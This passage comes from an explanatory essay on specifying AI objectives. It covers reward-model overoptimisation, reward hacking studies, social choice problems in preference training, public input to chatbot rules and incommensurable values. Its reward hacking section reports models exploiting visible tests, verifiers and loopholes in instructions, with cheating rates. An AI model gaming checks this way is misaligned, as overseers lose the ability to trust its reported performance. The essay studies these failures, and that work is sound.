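which is roughly how much utility people gain if the system spends a little more of the budget on that attribute. In the feed this is 1/(2x) for an attribute at level x. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the first two deserve priority. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal and the developers should stop. If they notice only at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), diversity and well-being have become more sensitive, and switching the objective to C + D would raise utility again.

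Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective built from the most sensitive attributes improves people's lives as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. Developers who keep updating the objective can therefore accumulate many small improvements. This requires that the system change the world slowly relative to how often they update the objective, not stop them from updating it, and not waste resources, for example by reducing diversity without gaining any revenue or engagement. If the system might waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

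Another option is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they are. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.71, revenue and engagement quality can rise to about 2.24 each, which raises utility from 17.4 to 17.9. The gain is small because most of the budget is already in use. It is also hard to tell a system to leave an attribute alone when nobody has listed it.

Updating the objective still requires measurement. Developers can switch to C + D at the right time only if they notice that well-being has fallen, and they left well-being out of the objective because it was so hard to measure. But they need less information than a complete objective would require. In this example, they only need to know which two attributes matter most at the moment.

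### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers often train chatbots with a learned proxy for human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when this training goes too far.

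Because asking people is expensive, the researchers let a large "gold" reward model play their part. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then optimised answers for the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored them. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks its favourite. The gold score for this method followed the formula

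R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and is back at its starting level when d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

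Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. These experiments are good evidence that optimising an imperfect copy of a standard can make results worse by that standard, but they do not test whether the standard reflects what people need.

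Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can safely go with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks making things worse. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that data helps very slowly. To double the possible improvement, log M has to be four times as large, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

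### Reward hacking

A system can also engage in reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. A simple experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately creates such a weakness. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the automatic checker reads only the last two, so a model that gets only those two right earns the same reward as one that solves the problem.

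Fixing one flaw in a reward can expose another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The researchers first rewarded it for covering the points that people had made. It learned to write far too many critiques, so its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. They then tried a score that also took irrelevant points into account, and late in training the model repeated identical critiques. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models that used their own verdicts to learn to write stories began inserting stray non-English text.

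In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that several leading models had exploited tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, mentions cases involving visible tests, cached answers and the evaluation's timer. Training can make such behaviour more common. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the rate of reward hacking in one small coding model rose from 4% to 41% after training that ended with reinforcement learning on automatic checks. The behaviour carried over to a different set of programming problems, where 5% to 40% of solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

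Rates of cheating can also be low. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. Only eight of these attempts earned any reward, and setting their scores to zero did not change the ranking of the models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 15.9% of runs under the loosest of four sets of instructions, in 5.7% under a stricter set, and in none under the two strictest.

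These percentages are not comparable because the tasks offered different opportunities to cheat and the researchers counted different things. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining them into one rate and does not conclude that larger models generally cheat more.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol supports simply writing better instructions, at least for gaps the writer already knows about. But GLM-5.2, another model in the same study, found a loophole in the wording of the strictest prohibition. Reward hacking is therefore good evidence that written objectives have gaps, but weaker evidence that assistance games are the remedy, because none of these experiments compared a system that was uncertain about its objective with one that was not.

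### When an imperfect objective is good enough

Some imperfect proxies do no harm however hard a system optimises them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that equals the true value X plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, then the expected true value of an option whose proxy score is m is

m × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z vary equally, each extra point on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of true value, so the gain is smaller than the rise in the proxy but optimising does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show, however, that when the errors are long-tailed, optimising the proxy can make the true value worse. The gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments did fall, so the errors of those reward models cannot have been only independent, normally distributed noise.

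Developers could also stop optimising early. In the feed example, they do not have to stop exactly at the best point. If revenue and engagement quality rise together beyond 5, utility stays above its starting level until the objective reaches about 13.6, which is 96% of its maximum, so mild optimisation would still leave people better off. Developers already limit optimisation, for example by penalising a chatbot for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

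Economists give similar advice about pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. It can be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to reward her for test scores, because the reward would draw her away from teaching creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs.

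It is hard to know when to stop optimizing. Developers can see the objective but not the true utility, and Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold model. The rule from Aouad and colleagues requires only the number of comparisons, but it assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to useful ones, collecting more comparisons would raise the recommended limit without improving the target.

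### Confident mistakes about people

Uncertainty makes a system easier to correct only if it learns the right things from what people do. Suppose a feed estimates whether users value stories about celebrity scandals. It assumes that they click on 30% of the posts they value and 10% of those they don't. In fact, scandal headlines attract clicks from 30% of users, including many who regret reading the story. After showing the stories 100 times and recording 30 clicks, the system multiplies the odds that users value them by

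(0.3/0.1)³⁰ × (0.7/0.9)⁷⁰ ≈ 4.7 million.

If the system started at even odds, it is now almost certain of something false. Under the rule from the off-switch example, it should defer to an objecting user only if the chance that she is mistaken is below about one in 4.7 million. More clicks would make it even more confident.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the natural assumption that people choose nearly the best move each time can be badly wrong. They compared several models of how players build houses in Minecraft, using a measure of prediction error called cross-entropy, where lower is better. Two models that made this assumption scored 12.2 and 6.9, while a model that simply learned from recordings of five people scored 1.9. The researchers trained their assistant with a model that combined the recordings with planning.

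These recordings can correct a mistaken model of people if the researchers know what each person was trying to do. The Minecraft researchers knew this because they had given each player the plan. Developers of a feed have no such plan to check against, so Milli and colleagues had to assume what the "See less often" button meant before they could interpret anything else.

Each of these models also includes only one person or assumes that everyone shares the same goals. A feed has many users, and even perfect knowledge of what each one wants would not determine whose wishes should prevail when they disagree.

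## The case for fair procedures when people disagree

Some users of a feed want more political news, and others want none. Some want posts removed that others think everyone should see. Because of such disagreements, some philosophers and computer scientists judge an AI system partly by how people chose its goals. In their view, the system succeeds if it follows principles that the people it affects could accept, or would settle on through a fair process.

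### Agreement without a shared morality

People who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism, and Gabriel starts from it. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument. If she built it into a powerful AI system, she would be imposing her values on people who reject them. Gabriel therefore asks which principles free and equal people could agree on for AI, possibly for different reasons, while still disagreeing about everything else.

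People with different beliefs may already agree on some principles. One person supports human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he sees them as part of a contract between citizen and state. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, so they would rule out some feeds without helping to choose among the rest. Rights to goods such as education give more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics also seem to converge. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found five recurring principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Some of this agreement is only verbal, since "fairness" can mean just an unbiased process or also include who ends up better off. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

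Rawls proposed a thought experiment for cases where people disagree. They choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit no one. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want some human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. People who didn't know whether they would be readers or victims of a false rumour would have reason to reject a feed that ranks posts by clicks alone.

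Nobody actually makes this choice, and theorists disagree about what people would choose. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would give everyone's welfare equal weight and maximise the total. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst-off.

Voting and public debate avoid that problem because real people take part. Gabriel adds that these processes can give a decision legitimacy. If people have endorsed a well-justified principle, they have a further reason to regard it as binding.

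### Claims on an AI system

Many developers aim for systems that follow human intentions, or that are "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that both aims are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to draft a letter refusing to return a deposit. The letter helps him and hurts his tenant, and the aim of being "helpful" doesn't settle how far the chatbot should go in helping him.

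Gabriel and Keeling also think these aims have the wrong kind of justification, because they don't account for the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes, which could differ from one setting to another. The tenant in the example never uses the chatbot, but he still has a claim to rules he could accept.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a health programme has one place left and two patients want it, one with a claim three times as strong as the other's. If the place always goes to the patient with the stronger claim, the weaker claim counts for nothing. A lottery with odds of 75% to 25% would match each patient's chance to the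 strength of their claim, and the talk's subtitle recommends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. A lottery matters more when many hospitals use the same algorithm, because without one they would all turn the second patient away. But a lottery sometimes gives the place to the patient who needs it less.

### Norms suited to a system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align each AI system with norms suited to its role instead of with preferences. The people with a stake in the system would negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should avoid harmful language.

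They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who compare chatbot answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, much as a driving examiner judges whether someone has driven well. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard rather than about what they would enjoy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a good human assistant as the ideal for a general-purpose AI assistant. A good human assistant does not assume she knows what her employer wants. She leaves hard personal choices to him and helps him make informed decisions. She gives weight to his values as well as his immediate requests, and she refuses to harm others on his behalf.

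Developers should combine people's answers differently depending on whether they are asking about preferences or norms. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Counting each answer equally makes sense if the aim is to give users immediate pleasure. But objections from the stories' writers may deserve more weight if developers want to find out what the chatbot ought to do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harmful content, they suggest asking the people most at risk, who often know more about the harm.

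They also prefer norms for practical reasons. A system that maximised the satisfaction of everyone's preferences would have to infer an enormous number of them, whereas a system that follows norms only has to learn a limited set of constraints. No developer has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, but competing developers may gain from common rules, as drivers gain from traffic lights.

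### When majorities go round in a circle

It might seem simpler to ask everyone and count the answers. Suppose a company has to choose how its chatbot responds when users ask about a divisive political issue. It can refuse to discuss the issue, set out both sides, or give a verdict. Three groups of equal size rank these policies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
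| Cautious users | Refuse | Both sides | Verdict |
| Curious users | Both sides | Verdict | Refuse |
| Users who dislike false balance | Verdict | Refuse | Both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer refusing over setting out both sides, two prefer setting out both sides over giving a verdict, and two prefer giving a verdict over refusing. So whichever policy the company adopts, a two-thirds majority would prefer a different one.

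Voting in rounds produces a winner, but whoever decides the order of the rounds determines which one, because in this example the policy left until last always wins. If the company holds the first vote between refusing and presenting both sides, refusing wins and then loses to giving a verdict. If the first vote is between presenting both sides and giving a verdict, presenting both sides wins and then loses to refusing.

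The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has at least three options and wants a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. The rule should rank X above Y if everyone does. Its ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking should always decide the result. Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all of these conditions.

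Despite the theorem, majority votes on three options do not go in circles if people's views lie along a single line, so that nobody ranks the middle option last. The chatbot example does not meet this condition, because every policy is some group's last choice. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel cites, thinks there is unlikely to be a perfect method of combining people's interests or values, but people can still compare the strengths and weaknesses of imperfect ones.

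### Why averaging does not solve it

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. If each group instead gives 10 points to its favourite policy, 5 to the next and 0 to the last, every policy gets 15 points in total. If the cautious users care twice as much as the others, their scores should be 20, 10 and 0. Refusing then wins with 25 points, against 20 for presenting both sides and 15 for giving a verdict, but only because someone has decided how to compare one group's feelings with another's.

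Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support averaging. Suppose each person's preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, which let us represent them by a number U_i(x) for every outcome x. Suppose also that the AI system's preferences obey these axioms, that everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely outcomes are, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the system must maximise

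U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but these mean something only if a unit of one person's utility is worth the same as a unit of another's. Doubling all of the cautious users' scores leaves their ranking and their choices between gambles unchanged, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which scale is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are reasonable, such as judging one person's severe illness to be worse than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. But they point out that such comparisons need a moral argument, which utility theory does not provide.

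### What preference training does with disagreement

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers are already combining their views, whether they intend to or not. The standard method gives each answer a score u and assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

This formula assumes that everyone shares one scale of preferences and makes random errors when comparing options. If 80% of comparisons favour *a*, it may be that everyone slightly prefers *a* and sometimes chooses *b* by mistake, or that 80 people in 100 firmly prefer *a* and 20 firmly prefer *b*. The method gives the same result in both cases.

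Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ, the method ranks answers by Borda count. In a Borda election, a voter gives each option one point for every option she ranks below it. In training, an answer's Borda count corresponds to the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

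In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Suppose that in every 100 users, the 80 richer ones would each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the 20 poorer ones would each gain 50. Showing it would do far more good than harm, with a total gain of 1,000 and a total loss of 80. But users would prefer other content in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

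The training does rank answers by average benefit if people's differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the information matters enormously to a few users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not by how much.

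The winner of a Borda count can also change when someone adds an option that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60 people prefer a short answer to a long one and 40 prefer the long one, so the short answer wins. The developers then add a third candidate, the long answer with spelling mistakes. Everyone prefers the correctly spelt version to the misspelt one, but the 40 still prefer the misspelt one to the short answer. The correctly spelt long answer now wins.

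| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against misspelt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long, misspelt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now wins, although 60% of people still prefer the short one. If that 60% falsely said they preferred the misspelt answer to the clean long one, the averages would be 60% for the short answer, 50% for the misspelt one and 40% for the long one, so the short answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers can have a reason to lie in this way.

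They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which standard had been used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which aim to get round a chatbot's safety training. One version of their model, which ranked answers by the low end of each range, did so for 13.4%, though it identified the more helpful answer slightly less often (66.2% of the time, against 68.2%). When the same model ranked answers by their average scores, it favoured the harmful reply for 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. That rule gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which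 seems right for instructions on making a weapon but less so for a joke about a politician.

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make such choices deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' views, can help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They can use it to see what each rule sacrifices, though it doesn't identify one rule as best for every purpose. For instance, a developer who knew that near-duplicate answers can change the result of a Borda count could remove the misspelt answer before asking anyone.

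### Trials of public input

A few companies have asked the public about general rules for chatbots. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes a trial by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans cast roughly 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they could add statements of their own. The researchers turned statements supported across different opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its answers.

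They then compared a model trained on this constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. The trial is good evidence that developers can train a usable model on rules from the public, but it cannot show that those rules were better, because the bias test itself reflects a view about what counts as an improvement.

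In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. Because this process revised a document, it gives less evidence than Anthropic's exercise about how public input changes a model's behaviour.

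A larger study the same year, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. The respondents' preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading language models. This is a problem for any method that asks people to choose between a model's answers, because they cannot choose an answer that no model offers.

### Who sets the agenda and who takes part

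Critics can argue that these processes leave the most important decisions to the organisers. In the Anthropic trial, researchers wrote the opening statements, removed unsuitable ones and turned the rest into principles. Participants could not vote on whether the company should build the model. They could add statements, which limited the organisers' control, and a company can publish the statements and votes so that outsiders can look for distortions. But a vote on how to organise the process would need organisers too, and Gabriel acknowledges this risk of a regress.

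The people who take part may also differ from the people affected. A thousand Americans cannot represent a chatbot's users in India or Brazil, and a feed can harm people who have no account. McKinlay and colleagues discuss a survey which found that Western ethical values dominated research on building moral principles into machines. Even a perfectly representative sample can fail a minority, because people who have never been the target of an antisemitic trope may not recognise one.

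Defenders would correct this by giving more influence to the people with most at stake, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal about harmful content. This works best when the harm falls on an identifiable group. It is harder to apply to political news, where almost everyone can claim a large stake.

### Fair processes with bad results

A fair procedure can produce an unjust result. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, and in a fair vote, most users might choose a feed that hides posts by an unpopular religious minority. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted many practices now regarded as seriously unjust, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

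One remedy is to limit what a process may decide. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that certain AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A critic can reply that this gives up the idea of using fair procedures to settle disagreements. If people may overrule a process because its result is unfair, they need a separate standard of fairness, and they disagree about that too.

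Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer by drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The religious minority could reasonably reject a rule that silences them, so the vote to hide their posts would not count as a fair agreement, however large the majority. This makes protecting minorities part of what fair agreement means. But people can disagree about which rejections are reasonable. A user who finds the minority's posts blasphemous might say that she reasonably rejects seeing them.

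Defenders of fair procedures can also treat agreements as temporary. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process that balances the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. A community that later recognises an injustice can change the rules, although the minority will already have suffered under the old ones.

### Failure to agree

People may not reach any agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that many AI systems have little effect on outsiders, so people who disagree can use different ones. One user can have a feed full of politics while her neighbour has one without any. This does not work for a feed that spreads rumours about people who don't use it. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards to avoid the worst results. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than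 on a single ranking of all possible outcomes.

Developers could instead follow rules that people would agree to if they negotiated. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin examine one such theory, resource-rational contractualism, in which people or machines use quicker methods to approximate the agreement that full negotiation would reach. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI and help AI systems reason efficiently about moral questions.

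Working out what people would agree to is much easier than negotiating with them, but it cannot give a company the same authority as their actual agreement. A landlord cannot enforce a lease that a tenant would have signed but never did. That the tenant would have signed shows, at most, that the terms were reasonable.

### Whether consultation confers authority

The trials so far resemble consultations more than elections, because the companies could ignore the results. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to its own. OpenAI decided for itself which of the public's disagreements with its Model Spec to act on. Both companies may have chosen well, but the public only advised them and did not authorise their decisions.

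Consultation can still reveal concerns that the developers missed. If the company publishes the results, outsiders can ask why it departed from them. This gives the public some influence over a company that cares about its reputation, though less than a right to overrule it would.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that better algorithms for combining views are not enough, and they call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. A legislature could create such a body. A company could also commit in advance to accept a public decision, but how binding that commitment was would depend on the company's governance and on whether its owners could later cancel it.

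## The case against a single scale

Even someone with full authority to decide, and nobody to disagree with her, might be unable to score her options. Some philosophers think that certain parts of success cannot be put on one scale, however careful the measurement. In their view, developers who insist on a single number for those parts are making a mistake, whichever number they choose.

### Many values, no common unit, no comparison

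Suppose a company can launch one of two home assistants. The private assistant deletes every conversation at midnight, so its owner has to mention her allergies again each day she wants a recipe. The helpful assistant keeps every conversation and reminds her of appointments she has forgotten. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) distinguishes several ideas that people confuse when they call such options incommensurable, and three of them matter here.

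One objection to a single scale is that there are many distinct values. Privacy and helpfulness, for example, may each matter in their own right, not just as sources of a single good such as pleasure. Another objection is that values lack a common unit, so nobody can say that privacy is worth 20 units more than helpfulness, or three times as much. The strongest objection is that some options cannot be compared at all, because no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them.

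Options can be compared even when the values involved have no common unit. An assistant that sends bedroom recordings to advertisers to answer a second sooner is worse than one that doesn't, although nobody can say by how many units. If a developer can rank a list of options completely, they can score them, such as 3 for the best, 2 for the next and 1 for the worst, and have a system maximise the score. The missing unit is a problem for weighted sums, which need an exchange rate between privacy and helpfulness. To show that no single scale is possible, a critic has to find options that can't be ranked against each other.

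Chang adds that options can be compared only in some respect. The private assistant is clearly better at keeping secrets, and a psychotherapist choosing between them might need to know nothing else. It is much harder to say which is the better home assistant overall.

### The small-improvement argument

Now add a third product, identical to the private assistant except that it answers slightly faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out what Chang calls the small-improvement argument, which runs as follows for the assistants:

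1. The private assistant is neither better nor worse than the helpful one.
2. The faster private assistant is better than the original private one.
3. The faster private assistant is not better than the helpful one.
4. So the private and helpful assistants are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

No set of scores fits these judgements. Let v(x) be the score of product x. If neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal, so step 1 requires v(private) = v(helpful). Step 2 requires v(faster) > v(private). Then v(faster) > v(helpful), which contradicts step 3. A system that scored the original two products equally would therefore choose the private one over the helpful one because of a speedup of a tenth of a second.

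Chang concludes in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that options can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". This fourth relation, parity, holds between options that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that the three familiar relations suit quantities such as length and weight, but not values.

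### Other explanations

The owner may not know enough to tell which assistant is better. Perhaps the helpful one is, and she would find this out by using each for a year. In that case step 1 is false and a single scale is possible.

The phrase "better overall" might also be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it might be neither true nor false that the private assistant is better. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out this explanation.

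If neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the judgements, the assistants might still be incomparable instead of on a par. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that the options were incomparable in a similar example about a legal and a musical career. Chang replies with a second argument, which adds a third assistant that is only as useful as the private one and far less private than the helpful one. The helpful assistant is clearly better than this third one, so the two are comparable. The third assistant's privacy is then improved in tiny steps until it matches the private one. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable, so the private and helpful assistants must be comparable.

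Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that the small steps change the kind of comparison. At the start, the helpful assistant is better on both privacy and helpfulness, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Once the other assistant becomes more private, comparing them requires that weighing, and whether it is possible is the point in dispute. Chang had already restricted her principle to options that involve a trade-off, after a referee made a similar point. Boot replies that if the advantage on one side is trivial, people can ignore it without weighing anything. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the reasoning exploits vagueness in "comparable", much like the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else exploits vagueness in "heap".

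These objections weaken the case for parity more than the case against a single precise score. If "better overall" is vague, several scales fit what people mean by it and none is uniquely correct. Developers have one correct scale to discover only if the explanation from ignorance is right, and people facing a choice find it hard to tell whether more information would settle it.

### Choosing without a ranking

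A person can choose sensibly between options that she cannot rank. Amartya Sen requires only that she choose something no worse than the alternatives, so she may take either the private or the helpful assistant. But Chang writes in *Human in the Loop!* that, setting aside outside reasons such as saving time, a person may always toss a coin between incomparable options but never between options on a par. When options are on a par, she can instead commit herself to one, which gives her a new reason to favour it. A company that commits itself to privacy then has a reason to choose the private design next time.

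Boot doubts that parity helps. The reasons for the chosen option still do not outweigh the reasons for the other, so he thinks the choice is as arbitrary as one between incomparable options.

Choosing anything that is "not worse" can also go wrong over time. Suppose the company sells the faster private assistant, replaces it with the helpful one, and later replaces that with the original private one. Neither replacement is worse than the product before it, but the company ends up with a slower version of the product it started with. A single score would prevent this, but so would a rule against adopting anything worse than an option the company has already given up. This rule resembles the philosopher John Broome's advice to stand by an earlier choice unless one is ready to disown it.

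### Vague terms and channels for dissent

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Chang's work to the development of AI systems. They argue that a word such as "safe" is vague, and that people who try to make it precise rely on different explanations of why it is vague.

| Explanation of the vagueness | Approach to AI it supports | Feedback it favours | Limitation |
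|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge: there is an exact boundary, but nobody may know where | Learning people's preferences | Observed behaviour and choices | Behaviour can be hard to observe, or observing it can require surveillance |
| Unsettled meaning: a word means what a community agrees it means | Definitions of fairness and tools for reducing bias | Whether outcomes are equitable | Different communities use the same word differently |
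| Incomparability: no further fact would fix the boundary | Respecting many values that no scheme fully captures | Refusal of unsuitable systems | Refusal alone may not produce a fairer alternative |

Russell's proposal for machines that learn an uncertain objective assumes that the objective is hard to specify because knowledge is missing. Such a machine can handle uncertainty about how much its owner values privacy only if there is an answer to learn. Dobbe and colleagues think developers need all three kinds of feedback and a fourth, dissent.

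Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as deliberate feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the basis of an agreement. Records of which assistant people buy would not show that a lodger objects to any assistant listening in a shared kitchen. Dobbe and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees dissent as the way democracies find out that a law needs changing. In her view, it also keeps a majority's decisions open to revision.

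Dobbe and colleagues want these channels at every stage. Before designing the assistant, the company would ask who is affected, including guests whose voices it records. When deciding what the software should represent, it would let people object to categories such as an owner's mood. It would test the assistant in real homes as well as against its specification. After the launch, people should be able to leave without penalty and to propose changes that the company seriously considers. Being able to propose changes, which Dobbe and colleagues call voice, matters more when people depend on a platform and cannot easily leave.

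Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they change Chang's idea of parity. She developed it for a single person or authority weighing options, whereas they apply it to groups with different interests and unequal power. If the lodger is certain that the private assistant is better and the owner is equally certain that it is worse, they disagree, but neither judges the options to be on a par. Dissent is useful in cases of both parity and disagreement, but it can resolve a disagreement only if someone has the authority to act on it.

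### When people adopt the metric as their goal

Using a number can change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for when people adopt a simplified metric as their own goal. Someone who joined a social network to share photographs with friends might, a year later, choose what to photograph by how many likes she expects.

Goodhart's law describes a measure that drifts away from a goal people still have, so they can notice the gap. After value capture, they may no longer see a gap. If developers asked the photographer whether the network gives her what she wants, she might sincerely say yes. Developers who rely on users' answers to correct a metric could therefore be relying on answers the metric has already shaped. But a change in someone's goals is not always a loss. A runner who starts timing herself may discover that she loves racing.

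Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue that AI systems are so good at optimising metrics that they make the familiar problems with metrics worse. They recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. With several metrics, it is harder to improve one score by damaging something that another measures. But using several metrics leaves open which should give way when they conflict, which was Jensen's complaint about managers with more than one goal. Qualitative accounts can reveal something that none of the metrics covers. For example, an assistant's owner might explain that she has stopped discussing her health at home, even though the assistant scores high on both privacy and helpfulness.

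### Weights that nobody states

Defenders of a single scale can answer that every AI system in use already reflects a trade-off among goals. A company that refuses to state how it weighs those goals still weighs them, but outsiders cannot examine its choices.

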